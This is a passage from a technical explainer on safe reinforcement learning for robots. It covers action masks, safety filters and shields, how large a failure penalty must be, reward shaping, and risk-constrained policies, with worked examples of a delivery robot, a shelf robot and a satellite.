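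The agents depended on the mask, however. When the researchers removed it after training, the average score on the largest map fell to 17 points, and the agent chose an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Training with a mask doesn't teach an agent to avoid the actions it blocks, so the mask has to stay in place as long as the agent operates.

The rules of a game determine which commands are invalid, but for a robot, someone has to know which actions are dangerous, including those that lead to disaster several moves later. On the grid, the mask has to forbid stepping from M1 onto the wet square as well as stepping from Start into the pit.

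Several researchers have tried to learn such a list. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, define a *barrier function* that is 0 for an acceptable action and −∞ for an unacceptable one. They keep it separate from the reward estimates and use it only to rule actions out. The agent is allowed up to a fixed number of damaging events per episode, possibly zero, and an action is acceptable if the agent can still be certain of staying within that limit after taking it. Calculating the barrier requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so an approximate model is enough if it correctly identifies the possible transitions.

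*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), by the same four researchers, covers the case where no damage is acceptable. The agent can then learn the barrier independently of the rewards, in finite expected time. Permanently marking an action as unsafe after one accident is correct here, unlike in a table of reward estimates, because the barrier records only whether damage is possible. But if every action carries some risk, the agent eventually marks every action as unsafe.

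The yes-or-no function from the previous section, called a *binary safety critic*, does the same job with a neural network. Castellano and colleagues tested theirs on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The agent tried only actions that the network currently classified as safe, and used the resulting failures to correct the network. This agent failed less often during training than one with a standard safety critic, and almost never afterwards. The standard critic did as well only with a wide safety margin, which ruled out many harmless actions. The binary critic still depends on a known safe starting set and on each action having only one possible result.

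### Safety filters and shields

A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces dangerous ones before they take effect. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this need not make the agent worse at its task, contrary to what engineers have often assumed.

Oh and colleagues' proof concerns a perfect filter, which keeps the agent in the largest set of states where it can remain forever with no chance of failure. The filter allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces every other action with one that is. They prove that an agent training behind this filter never fails, that any learning algorithm that normally converges still does, and that the best policy the agent can learn earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

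The last result follows from comparing the two sets of policies. The filter turns whatever the agent proposes into safe behaviour, so the agent can't do better than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves safe policies unchanged, so the agent can match the best safe policy without a safety penalty in the task reward.

The agent must start inside the safe set, and the perfect filter must already exist. Exact methods for building one become impractical above about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40. One filter simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still stop safely afterward. It had no violations in two tasks, each repeated with five random seeds. Another filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Agents trained with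 either filter earned at least as much task reward as the other agents.

If every action carries a one-in-a-million risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) handles this case by allowing a small failure probability. Its *shield* gives the agent a risk allowance and updates it after every move. The allowances for the possible next states can't average more than the current one, and each must be at least the lowest failure probability achievable from that state.

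On the grid, suppose the robot is at M1 with an allowance of 0.05. Moving onto the wet square requires an allowance of at least 0.1, because even the best policy from there fails one time in ten. The shield therefore limits the probability of taking the short route to one half, the same limit that a constraint budget of 0.05 gave earlier. If the allowance equals the lowest achievable failure probability, the robot maximises task reward among the safest policies, which is the safety-first ordering. The guarantee holds during training and later use, but the designer must know every transition probability that affects safety.

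A filter also needs a rule for when no safe action exists, such as when someone pushes the robot too hard. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that chooses the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep clear of a protected area, which could represent a bystander. While walking with the filter, the robot stayed clear in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of its task reward. It also learned to fall away from the protected area after a hard push instead of trying to keep its balance.

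This filter is trained to minimise the size of its correction to the robot's action plus a weight times the predicted harm, so the designer must again choose a safety weight. In a simple test with one moving object, cutting the maximum weight to a quarter of its chosen value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%, while doubling it from that value made almost no difference. Choosing this weight is probably easier than choosing P, since the designer has to balance it against the size of a correction and not against the whole task reward. Zhang and colleagues note that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

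### What the ordering gives up

All these methods assume that safety should come first, but applying that rule literally has strange results. Suppose the old route fails once in ten thousand trips and earns a reward of 8, while a new route fails 0.99 times in ten thousand and earns 0.01. A safety-first ordering ranks the new route higher, and would do so even if the old route earned a billion or the difference in risk were one in a trillion.

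In most problems with random outcomes, two policies rarely have exactly the same failure probability, so the task reward rarely affects the choice. The robot's choice may then depend on differences too small to measure in practice. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 0.9 in 10,000 with reasonable confidence would take more than seven million trips on each route.

The humanoid lost task reward in this way. In the test with hard pushes, the average task reward was 80 with Zhang and colleagues' filter and 115.5 with the best competing filter. Their filter kept 85.45% of episodes safe and the competing filter 84.52%, a difference small enough to be chance.

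The ordering still favors staying home, since a robot that never leaves has no accidents. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by ranking policies by their chance of reaching the goal, which makes staying home a failure. But under the same rule, a climber caught in a storm should press on with a 1% chance of reaching the summit, because turning back for good leaves no chance. If getting home alive also counts as reaching the goal, the safest plan is again never to leave. Real climbers both set out and turn back, so whatever they say about the value of their lives, they must be weighing the summit against the danger.

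A robot that works indefinitely faces the opposite problem. If every trip carries some risk, an accident will eventually happen on either route, so both have a failure probability of 1. The routes tie on safety, and the robot chooses between them by task reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the short route is worth about 92 and the long one about 80, so the robot takes the short route, even though it is a hundred times more dangerous. To avoid this, the designer has to compare risks over a fixed number of trips.

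A rule that puts safety first but ignores small differences in risk can produce circular preferences. Suppose routes A, B and C fail 1, 1.8 and 2.6 times in ten thousand trips and give rewards of 8, 9 and 10, and we treat any difference in risk below 1 in ten thousand as a tie. Then B beats A and C beats B because they give more reward, but A beats C because it is safer. A fixed limit on failure probability avoids the circle. With a limit of 2 in ten thousand, B is the best single route. The designer then has to choose the limit, and below it the robot will accept extra risk for even a tiny gain in reward.

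## How large must a penalty be when failure can be avoided?

If an agent can do its job without risk, the designer doesn't have to decide how much risk a reward is worth. The penalty only has to be large enough to keep the agent on a safe policy. Kolobov and colleagues found such a penalty by guessing. For systems in which each action has only one possible result and at least one policy never fails, several papers give formulas instead. These formulas often give a larger penalty than necessary, and their inputs are hard to measure, but they show which features of a problem require a large penalty.

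### When leaving safety never pays

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues ask when an agent with a failure penalty behaves exactly like an agent with an absolute ban on failure. Their answer builds on the viability kernel, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Outside it, the agent can influence only how soon it fails. An agent that starts inside the kernel can therefore fail only if it takes an action that leads out of the kernel.

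No fatal move is worth making if every state outside the kernel has a lower value than every state inside it. When time passes in steps, the reward for the move itself also matters, so the condition becomes

r_fatal + γ × (highest value outside) < r_safe + γ × (lowest value inside)

Here r_fatal is the highest reward for any move that ends outside the kernel, and r_safe is the lowest reward for any move that ends inside it. The condition is stricter than necessary because it compares the best unviable state with the worst viable one even if no single move connects them.

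A larger penalty lowers the left side, since every policy that starts from an unviable state eventually receives the penalty. The right side is the value of the best policy that never fails, which doesn't depend on P. The condition therefore holds once P is large enough, provided the delay between entering an unviable state and failing can't exceed some limit T. Without such a limit, an agent could postpone failure until discounting had reduced any penalty to almost nothing.

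From an unviable state, the agent collects at most T + 1 rewards and then receives a penalty that is worth at least γ^T × P. Putting this into the condition gives a penalty that is always sufficient:

P* = [ R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_fatal − r_safe)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

The first term in the brackets is the most the agent can earn on the way to failure. R is the highest reward for any action in an unviable state, and the fraction after it adds up the discounts over T + 1 steps. The second term is the largest advantage a fatal move can have over a safe one at the moment of choice. We divide it by γ because it comes one step earlier than the rest. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy, so the threshold is higher when even that policy does poorly from some viable state. Dividing by γ^T makes up for discounting, because the penalty can be up to T steps away.

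Massiani and colleagues prove that for any penalty above P*, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much task reward as the best policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further makes no difference to an agent inside the kernel, since it never receives the penalty. The grid behaved in the same way for penalties above 8.1. (The equivalence holds only for a complete ban on failure, and the paper gives a counterexample in which the designer tolerates a small risk.)

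A finite penalty can make an agent avoid failure entirely because the agent receives all of it for even the slightest failure. Many engineers instead use penalties that grow smoothly with the size of a violation, such as its square, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that these usually enforce the constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for each unit by which it exceeds a speed limit, and the penalty is w times the square of the excess. The robot scores highest by exceeding the limit by 1/(2w), which is above zero for any finite w. If the penalty is instead w times the excess itself, any w above 1 keeps the robot within the limit.

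### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf of length 1. It can stand still or drive in either direction at a speed of 0.2. If it crosses the ledge at one end, it falls for a time T, hits the ground and breaks. The rewards encourage it to fall, because it loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling. The only exception is the far end of the shelf, where it can rest without losing points.

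Time runs continuously here, so a reward that comes after a time t counts for e^(−t/τ) of its size, where τ is the agent's time horizon. A small τ makes the agent short-sighted. With τ = 1, a robot at the ledge compares two values:

drive to the far end: −(1 − e^(−5)) = −0.993

fall: (1 − e^(−T)) − P × e^(−T)

The drive takes 5 units of time and has a value of −0.993. If the fall lasts 1 unit, its value is 0.632 − 0.368P, which is lower than the drive's once P exceeds about 4.4. If the fall lasts 5 units, its value is 0.993 − 0.0067P, and P has to exceed about 295 for the fall to be worse than the drive.

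Almost all of the increase in the threshold comes from discounting, which leaves 37% of the penalty after 1 unit of time but only 0.67% after 5. Without a penalty, the longer fall beats the drive by 1.99 points, not much more than the shorter fall's 1.63. Each further unit of falling multiplies the required penalty by about e, or 2.7, and a fall of 10 units requires a penalty of about 43,900.

A more far-sighted agent gives more weight to a distant penalty, but it also gives more weight to other distant losses. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is about 59 if the horizon is 0.2 and about 4.2 if the horizon is 1.5. For longer horizons the threshold rises again, towards 6, because the robot counts nearly all of the 5 points it will lose on the drive. The horizon also affects how the robot does its job, so the designer can't choose it based on the penalty alone.

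### Penalising the first certain sign of failure

The designer can avoid most of this growth by giving the penalty earlier. For the fall of 5 units, the penalty must exceed 295 if the robot receives it on hitting the ground, but only 1.99 if the robot receives it on crossing the ledge, when the fall becomes unavoidable. If the episode also ends at the ledge, so that the robot earns nothing by falling, a penalty of 1 is enough. Massiani and colleagues recommend in general that if one unviable state leads to another, the designer should penalise whichever comes first.

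The early sign must mean that failure is certain. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues give an exact test for a safety cost that could replace the penalty at the moment of failure. From any viable state, the expected total cost must be zero for every safe policy and positive for every other policy. A cost for being near the ledge doesn't pass, because a robot can drive there and return. Such a cost might also make the robot avoid a useful part of the shelf.

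A designer who can't identify the point of no return can try to predict it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state and action will lead to failure. They multiply this probability by a safety weight and subtract the result from the reward at every step. To derive a minimum weight, they assume that the predicted risk rises linearly during any episode that ends in failure, and they count only the steps after the risk passes a warning level.

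For an episode that starts with no predicted risk and fails after ten steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their formula gives a minimum weight of 11.6 if the warning level is 0.9. With a level of 0.5, the warning comes four steps sooner and a weight of 4.1 is enough. The formula makes the strong assumption that predicted risk rises in a straight line, but in a deterministic system a single move can take the agent from complete safety to certain failure. In tests on four simulated robots, with three runs each, Zhang and Guo's agents earned more reward with fewer failures than agents trained with two standard constrained methods, but the tests don't establish whether the minimum weight was right.

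### Rewards that raise the threshold

Massiani and colleagues' second example is a satellite that can move towards or away from a planet but has only a weak thruster. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided its possible distances and speeds into a grid of 401 by 301 points and calculated the values by value iteration, with a discount factor of 0.6.

In the simplest version of the task, the satellite gets a reward of 1 for resting at one particular distance and 0 everywhere else. Any positive penalty is enough here. The satellite can't reach the reward from an unviable state, so only the penalty affects that state's value.

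A reward given only at the target gives a learning agent little guidance, so designers often use *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards along the way. Massiani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was within 1 unit of the target distance, whatever its speed. The required penalty rose to 111. A satellite moving through this band too fast to stop before it leaves radio range earns the same reward at that moment as one in a stable position.

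They then tried a reward that discouraged high speeds and heavy thruster use. The satellite lost 1 point per step at high speed, plus the square of its thrust, which was at most 1. This time the required penalty was 136. Some viable states were now worth less than unviable ones, because a fast satellite that could still recover lost points by doing so.

The penalties in both versions had to be around a hundred times larger than the rewards, which were of size 1 or 2, in large part because the discount factor was low. With γ = 0.6, a crash nine steps away counts for only 1% of its penalty.

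A designer can predict the direction of these effects from the condition for safety. Positive rewards in viable states and negative rewards in unviable ones never raise the threshold, because they widen the gap between viable and unviable states. Reversing these signs can raise it. The designer rarely knows exactly where the boundary is, but may know that some states are clearly on one side. For the satellite, a bonus that required a low speed as well as the right distance would no longer reward a satellite that was moving quickly towards failure.

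### Agents that fail on purpose

Negative rewards in viable states can make failure the best option even when the goal is close. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example with four states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other leads to a middle state that is one move from the goal. Every move costs 1 point, including the move into the unsafe state. Reaching the goal costs 2 and failing costs 1, so the optimal policy is to fail. The goal becomes the better choice only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is above 2.

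For deterministic problems without discounting, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the general formula (r_max − r_min) × D. The highest and lowest task rewards are r_max and r_min, and D is the most moves an agent can take to end the episode under any policy that ends it. In the four-state example this gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is the exact minimum. In other problems a smaller penalty is often enough, although they present the formula as the exact minimum in general. If the wet square on our grid were dry, D would be 7 and the formula would give 70, but any positive penalty would make the robot avoid the pit, because it would lose the reward of 10 at the goal by falling in.

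The same problem appears in simulations that end an episode as soon as a robot loses its balance. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum was penalized at every moment, and ending the episode early created a false optimum in which the pendulum left the permitted range to avoid further penalties. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works and receives no reward after death. The agent takes an action that leads to certain death if one is available and all rewards are negative, but avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative.

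These cases also show that the formula for P* can give too small a penalty. If every reward in the unviable states is negative, the formula assumes that the agent keeps losing points for as long as it can delay failure, even though it may be able to fail immediately. The designer should then set R to 0, which always gives a sufficient penalty.

A common way to discourage an agent from ending the episode early is an *alive bonus*, a fixed reward for every step before failure. If the bonus outweighs the penalty for each step, the agent gains nothing by failing early. But the bonus can become the agent's main source of reward. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, with an extra reward for random behaviour. As they increased that extra reward, the robot sometimes learned to stand still and collect only the alive bonus.

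### A simpler bound

The formula for P* requires V_min, which the designer can't know without solving much of the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a bound that needs only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay before failure. In its setup, an agent that fails stays in a failure state forever and receives a penalty C at every step.

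Let H be the largest number of steps, counting the fatal move, before the agent starts to receive this penalty. For a car, H depends mainly on how long it takes to stop, because if the driver brakes too late, any crash happens before the car would have stopped.

After a fatal move, the agent receives at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. Its total is therefore at most

r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

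An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The fatal move is the worse choice if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The bound assumes the least favourable case on both sides. The agent earns the highest possible reward all the way to failure, while the safe alternative offers the lowest possible reward forever. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives these figures:

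| Discount factor γ | Longest delay H | Share of the penalty left after the delay | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 90% | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.003% | 37,600 | 376,000 |

The last column is C/(1 − γ), the total value of receiving C forever. Most programs end the episode at failure and give the penalty once, so the designer needs this total rather than C. Using the 0.106 from the first row as a single penalty would make the penalty a hundred times too small. Thomas and colleagues used that row's settings for their simulated robots, and their program applies the full C/(1 − γ) when the agent fails.

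With a delay of 10 steps, the required single penalty is similar for both discount factors, because the lower factor weakens the penalty but also reduces the total task reward at stake. With a delay of 100 steps, one required penalty is more than 2,000 times the other.

The bound also shows how an alive bonus works. If we add a bonus b to every reward before failure, both r_max and r_min rise by b. Their difference stays the same, so the required C falls by b. In a task that ends only through failure, giving the agent b for each safe step has the same effect as adding b to the penalty for each step after failure.

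Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound that uses the number of states, n, instead of H. They trained a program to switch a simulated vehicle between an experimental controller and a trusted backup, using the experimental one as much as possible. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, an agent that returns to a state must repeat the same loop forever, so a policy that ever fails does so within n moves. A penalty of r_max/(γ^n(1 − γ)) is therefore enough when no task reward is negative. With this penalty, if the best policy has a negative value from a given starting state, no safe policy exists from that state.

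For realistic numbers of states, the bound is enormous. The satellite's grid has 120,701 points. With γ = 0.6 and the reward for being near the target distance, the formula gives a number with more than 26,000 digits, although a penalty of 111 is enough. The largest ordinary floating-point number has about 309 digits, so a computer would store the penalty as infinity.

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of an episode, which was 150 or 400 steps. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, this gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485. They point out that an explicit figure helps a programmer choose a suitable number format.

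### Where the guarantees stop

All the discounted bounds depend on a limit to how long an agent can delay unavoidable failure, and some standard models of motion have no such limit. In a common model of walking, some falls are unavoidable but take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the model. In numerical studies of similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. They make the same point about a model of honeybee landing, in which the bee slows down so steadily that touchdown would take forever. Real bees land because they extend their legs before they reach the surface.

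Even if a limit exists, the designer may not know it. A car's stopping time is easy to measure, but a walking robot may be able to stagger for a long time before it falls. The designer must also know that a safe policy exists, because no penalty can help if no policy can meet the safety limit. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies a growing penalty to the training of small language models, suggests setting the safety limit from acceptable answers that a model has already produced.

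The proofs also assume that the agent knows the exact value of every state. When values are stored in a table, lowering the value of a falling robot doesn't change the values of the shelf. In a value network it can, because states share weights. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with such a network. Small errors in the values may hide the boundary between viable and unviable states. When the researchers gave the satellite no task reward and a penalty of 1, every viable state had a value of exactly 0, but some unviable states had values within 0.01 of 0.

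Removing the discount would keep the penalty at full strength, but it can leave a network with too little to learn from. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports a test in which a network had to estimate a one-legged robot's chance of staying upright for 500 steps. Training required only that failures have a value of 0 and that the estimate for every other state match the estimate for the next one. The network labelled every state as unsafe, which satisfies both requirements. The authors therefore recommend also giving the network a set of target states that count as success.

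Some algorithms keep the policy random, which rules out perfect safety. Soft actor-critic, a popular method for training robots, rewards randomness, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. Under its optimal policy, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(value/temperature), so even a fatal action keeps some probability. If an agent has one safe action and one fatal action worth 10 points less, it chooses the fatal one about once in 22,000 times at a temperature of 1, but 12% of the time at a temperature of 5. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that no finite penalty removes this risk entirely. But when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action is safe in every state where failure can still be avoided. The designer can therefore train the robot with randomness, then have it always take the most likely action.

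Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems if the agent can start in a state from which it can avoid failure regardless of the noise. If there are no such states, they expect a failure penalty to make the agent worse at its task. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a state viable if some policy has a high enough probability of avoiding failure for a fixed number of steps. This requirement is weaker, so more states of a real machine can meet it, but the designer has to decide what probability is high enough.

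## What does the penalty decide when some risk is unavoidable?

If an agent can do its job without any risk, the size of the penalty doesn't matter once it is above some threshold. Most real machines can't avoid all risk, because they can slip or lose a sensor. For these machines, the penalty determines how much task reward the agent will give up to make failure less likely.

### The price of a failure

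Take two policies, a riskier one that earns more and a safer one that earns less. Let R be the average task reward of each and f its failure probability. Without discounting, the safer policy has the higher value when

R_safer − P × f_safer > R_risky − P × f_risky

which rearranges to

P > (R_risky − R_safer) / (f_risky − f_safer)

The safer policy has the higher expected return when P exceeds the task reward given up divided by the reduction in failure probability. P is therefore an exchange rate between task reward and risk. With P = 1,000, the agent will give up at most 10 points of task reward to lower its failure probability by one percentage point. The rule also holds with discounting if we discount each failure according to when it happens. At M1 on the grid, the long route gives up 0.729 points and removes a discounted risk of 0.09, so the threshold is 0.729/0.09 = 8.1, as found earlier.

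The two delivery routes had failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. Suppose the robot earns 10 on the short route and 8 on the long one, but only if it arrives. (The earlier figures of 10 and 8 were averages over all trips, and would put the two thresholds below at 202 and 80,000.) The averages are now 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and 0.9999 × 8 = 7.9992, so the long route beats the short one when

P > (9.9 − 7.9992) / (0.01 − 0.0001) = 192

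Staying home earns nothing and risks nothing. It beats the long route when P > 7.9992/0.0001 = 79,992.

| Penalty P | Best option | Average task reward | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 192 | Short route | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 192 to 79,992 | Long route | 7.9992 | 100 |
| Above 79,992 | Stay home | 0 | 0 |

The middle range is wide, so a designer who wants the robot to take the long route has plenty of room for error in setting the penalty. But the thresholds depend on the risks, which the designer may not know well. If the long route fails twice as often as expected, the robot stays at home once the penalty reaches about 40,000, instead of 80,000. The thresholds also depend on which routes are open. If roadworks close the long route, a penalty of 1,000 keeps the robot at home, because the short route is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1.

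When the choice is continuous, there may be no range of penalties that produces the same behaviour. Suppose a robot chooses its speed v, earns v points per trip, fails with probability v²/1,000 and loses P points if it fails. Its best speed is 500/P. A penalty of 100 gives a speed of 5 and a 2.5% chance of failure, while a penalty of 200 gives a speed of 2.5 and a chance of about 0.6%. Raising P always slows the robot, but no finite P stops it. The finite threshold that Kolobov and colleagues proved doesn't exist here, because it requires a smallest gap in risk between policies.

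### Optimal for which problem?

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, proves that a large enough penalty "preserves optimality", but only relative to the best policy that never fails. For the delivery robot, that policy is staying home, so a penalty of 100,000 preserves optimality by this standard even though the robot delivers nothing.

Someone who wants the most deliveries and doesn't care about wrecked robots would say that any penalty above 192 destroys the optimal policy. But if a wreck does as much harm as 5,000 points of task reward do good, then P = 5,000 describes the problem correctly, and the long route is optimal. Whether a penalty destroys the optimal policy therefore depends on which problem the designer wants the robot to solve.

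One kind of added reward does leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for a move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N moves, each potential along the way enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last potentials remain:

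shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The policy doesn't affect the starting state s_0. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the other extra term shrinks to zero in a discounted task that never ends, provided the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent may still collect positive shaping rewards while going round a loop, but this can't raise its total.

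On the grid, a potential of −5 on the wet square and 0 elsewhere would work as a warning. Stepping from M1 onto M2 gives 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. The next move off M2 gives +5, which is discounted to 4.5, so the two cancel. The robot gets the +5 even if it slips into the pit. The warning may help it learn faster, as Ng and colleagues found for well-chosen potentials, but it can't lower the short route's total discounted reward.

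We can write a safety penalty as a potential of −P/γ in the pit and 0 everywhere else, since entering the pit then gives γ × (−P/γ) = −P. Because the episode ends there, no later term cancels the penalty, so the total shaping reward depends on whether the policy leads to the pit. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that such a leftover term can make an agent choose a worse outcome. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the agent picks the state with reward 0 for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ concludes that the state where an episode ends must have a potential of zero.

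The alive bonus changes the problem for the same reason. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, because it is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. When episodes can end, a positive constant favors policies that make them last longer.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without the potential form can change the best policy in some problem, unless it merely rescales the rewards or the designer knows more about the problem. A safety penalty has to change the best policy if the short route earns the most task reward but the designer prefers another route.

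### When the designer accepts a fixed risk

Many designers would rather cap the probability of a catastrophe than choose a penalty for it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples from spacecraft docking and intensive care. The cap can't always be replaced by a penalty, because often no penalty singles out the policy that just meets the cap.

Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that makes a single choice. The safe action earns nothing. The risky action earns a reward of 1 before leading to certain failure, and it incurs a safety cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward and expected cost, after one step of discounting, are both 0.1 × θ. The best permitted policy therefore takes the risky action with probability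 0.1.

This agent fails 10% of the time despite a limit of 0.01 because the limit applies to discounted risk. A designer who wants to limit the chance of failure to 1% has to leave the discount out of the safety cost.

Now replace the limit with a penalty. It arrives one step after the reward, so the agent's value is

0.1θ − 0.01θP = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

If P is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best choice is θ = 1, which means certain failure. If P is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0. At exactly 10, the value is zero for every θ, so the right policy ties with θ = 0 and θ = 1. The limit of 0.01 doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it to 0.05 would not change the set of optimal policies.

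The best policy under a risk limit usually has to choose randomly between actions, but an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. A random policy can be optimal in an ordinary problem only if the actions it mixes have equal values. So any penalty that makes the right mixture optimal makes every other mixture of those actions optimal too. A complete ban on failure avoids this because it amounts to removing some actions, and the result is still an ordinary problem.

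*Strong duality*, a theorem that holds for constrained problems of this kind, seems to offer a solution. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot accepts one failure in 1,000 trips. The robot does best by taking the short route with probability 1/11 on each trip and the long route otherwise. This meets the limit exactly and earns 8.172 per trip on average.

To bring the limit into the penalised problem, we charge the robot only for risk beyond the limit and credit it for risk below. Its score is

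R − P × (f − 0.001)

For P below 192, the robot takes the short route and scores 9.9 − 0.009P, which falls as P rises. Above 192, it takes the long route and scores 7.9992 + 0.0009P, which rises with P. The score rises faster still once P is large enough that the robot stays home. The score is therefore lowest at P = 192, where it is 8.172. Strong duality guarantees that this minimum equals the best reward possible within the limit.

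So the theorem gives the right penalty and the right reward, but not the right policy. At P = 192, a robot that always takes the short route also scores 8.172, even though it fails ten times as often as the designer allows. Algorithms that adjust the penalty during training must handle the same tie.

The same problem arises outside safety costs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a place between them. The robot can do this by tossing a coin at every move, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that it will learn to. If time in the two regions is worth less than time in between, the robot spends half its time in between, which leaves too little for the two regions. If it is worth more, the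 robot settles permanently in one region. If all three places are worth the same, every policy earns the same reward.

### When a coin toss is unacceptable

Some designers need a machine that always does the same thing in the same situation, for example so that they can explain its behaviour. There may then be no fixed penalty that produces the best policy. Suppose the delivery problem also has a middle route, with a failure probability of 0.005 and an average reward of 8.5. If the failure probability is limited to 0.5%, this is the best single route. But it beats the short route only if P is above 280, and the long route only if P is below about 102, so no value of P leads the machine to choose it.

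*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a similar example from general optimisation. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, which is always smallest at one end of the range. If the weight c is below 1, the solution is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the solution is x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. The right answer lies between the two ends, and no weight produces it, because even at c = 1, when the ends tie, every point between them gives a higher value.

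Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty makes a safety requirement easy to weaken unnoticed. Lowering a safety weight can look like routine tuning, while raising a limit from 0.1% to 1% is a visible decision. They apply this criticism only to non-negotiable requirements. When a failure instead has a known price, such as the cost of a new robot, a penalty is probably the more accurate way to state the problem.

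The designer could instead drop the penalty and have the agent pick, in each state, the best-rewarded action whose estimated failure probability is within the limit. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that learning may then never converge. Its example has two squares in a row, with an unsafe state to the left and a goal to the right. The agent loses 1 point with every move, so it loses fewer points if it fails early. On the left square, it chooses to go left or right but sometimes moves the opposite way. On the right square, it has no choice and either reaches the goal or moves back to the left square.

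Suppose attempts on the left square work 80% of the time, the robot gets from the right square to the goal 20% of the time, and the limit on the probability of failure is a lax 0.9. An agent that plans to go right calculates that going left once and then always going right would fail with probability 0.89. This is within the limit and saves points, so the agent switches to going left. But always going left fails with probability 0.95, which is over the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that prevents this oscillation, and a faster approximate version that errs on the side of safety.

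In some states no policy can meet the limit, but a robot in one of them must still act. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user set a minimum probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. Where the agent can achieve that probability, it minimises cost. Elsewhere, it gives priority to raising its chance of reaching the goal safely. Lee and colleagues similarly fall back on the least unsafe action.

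### A limit and a penalty together

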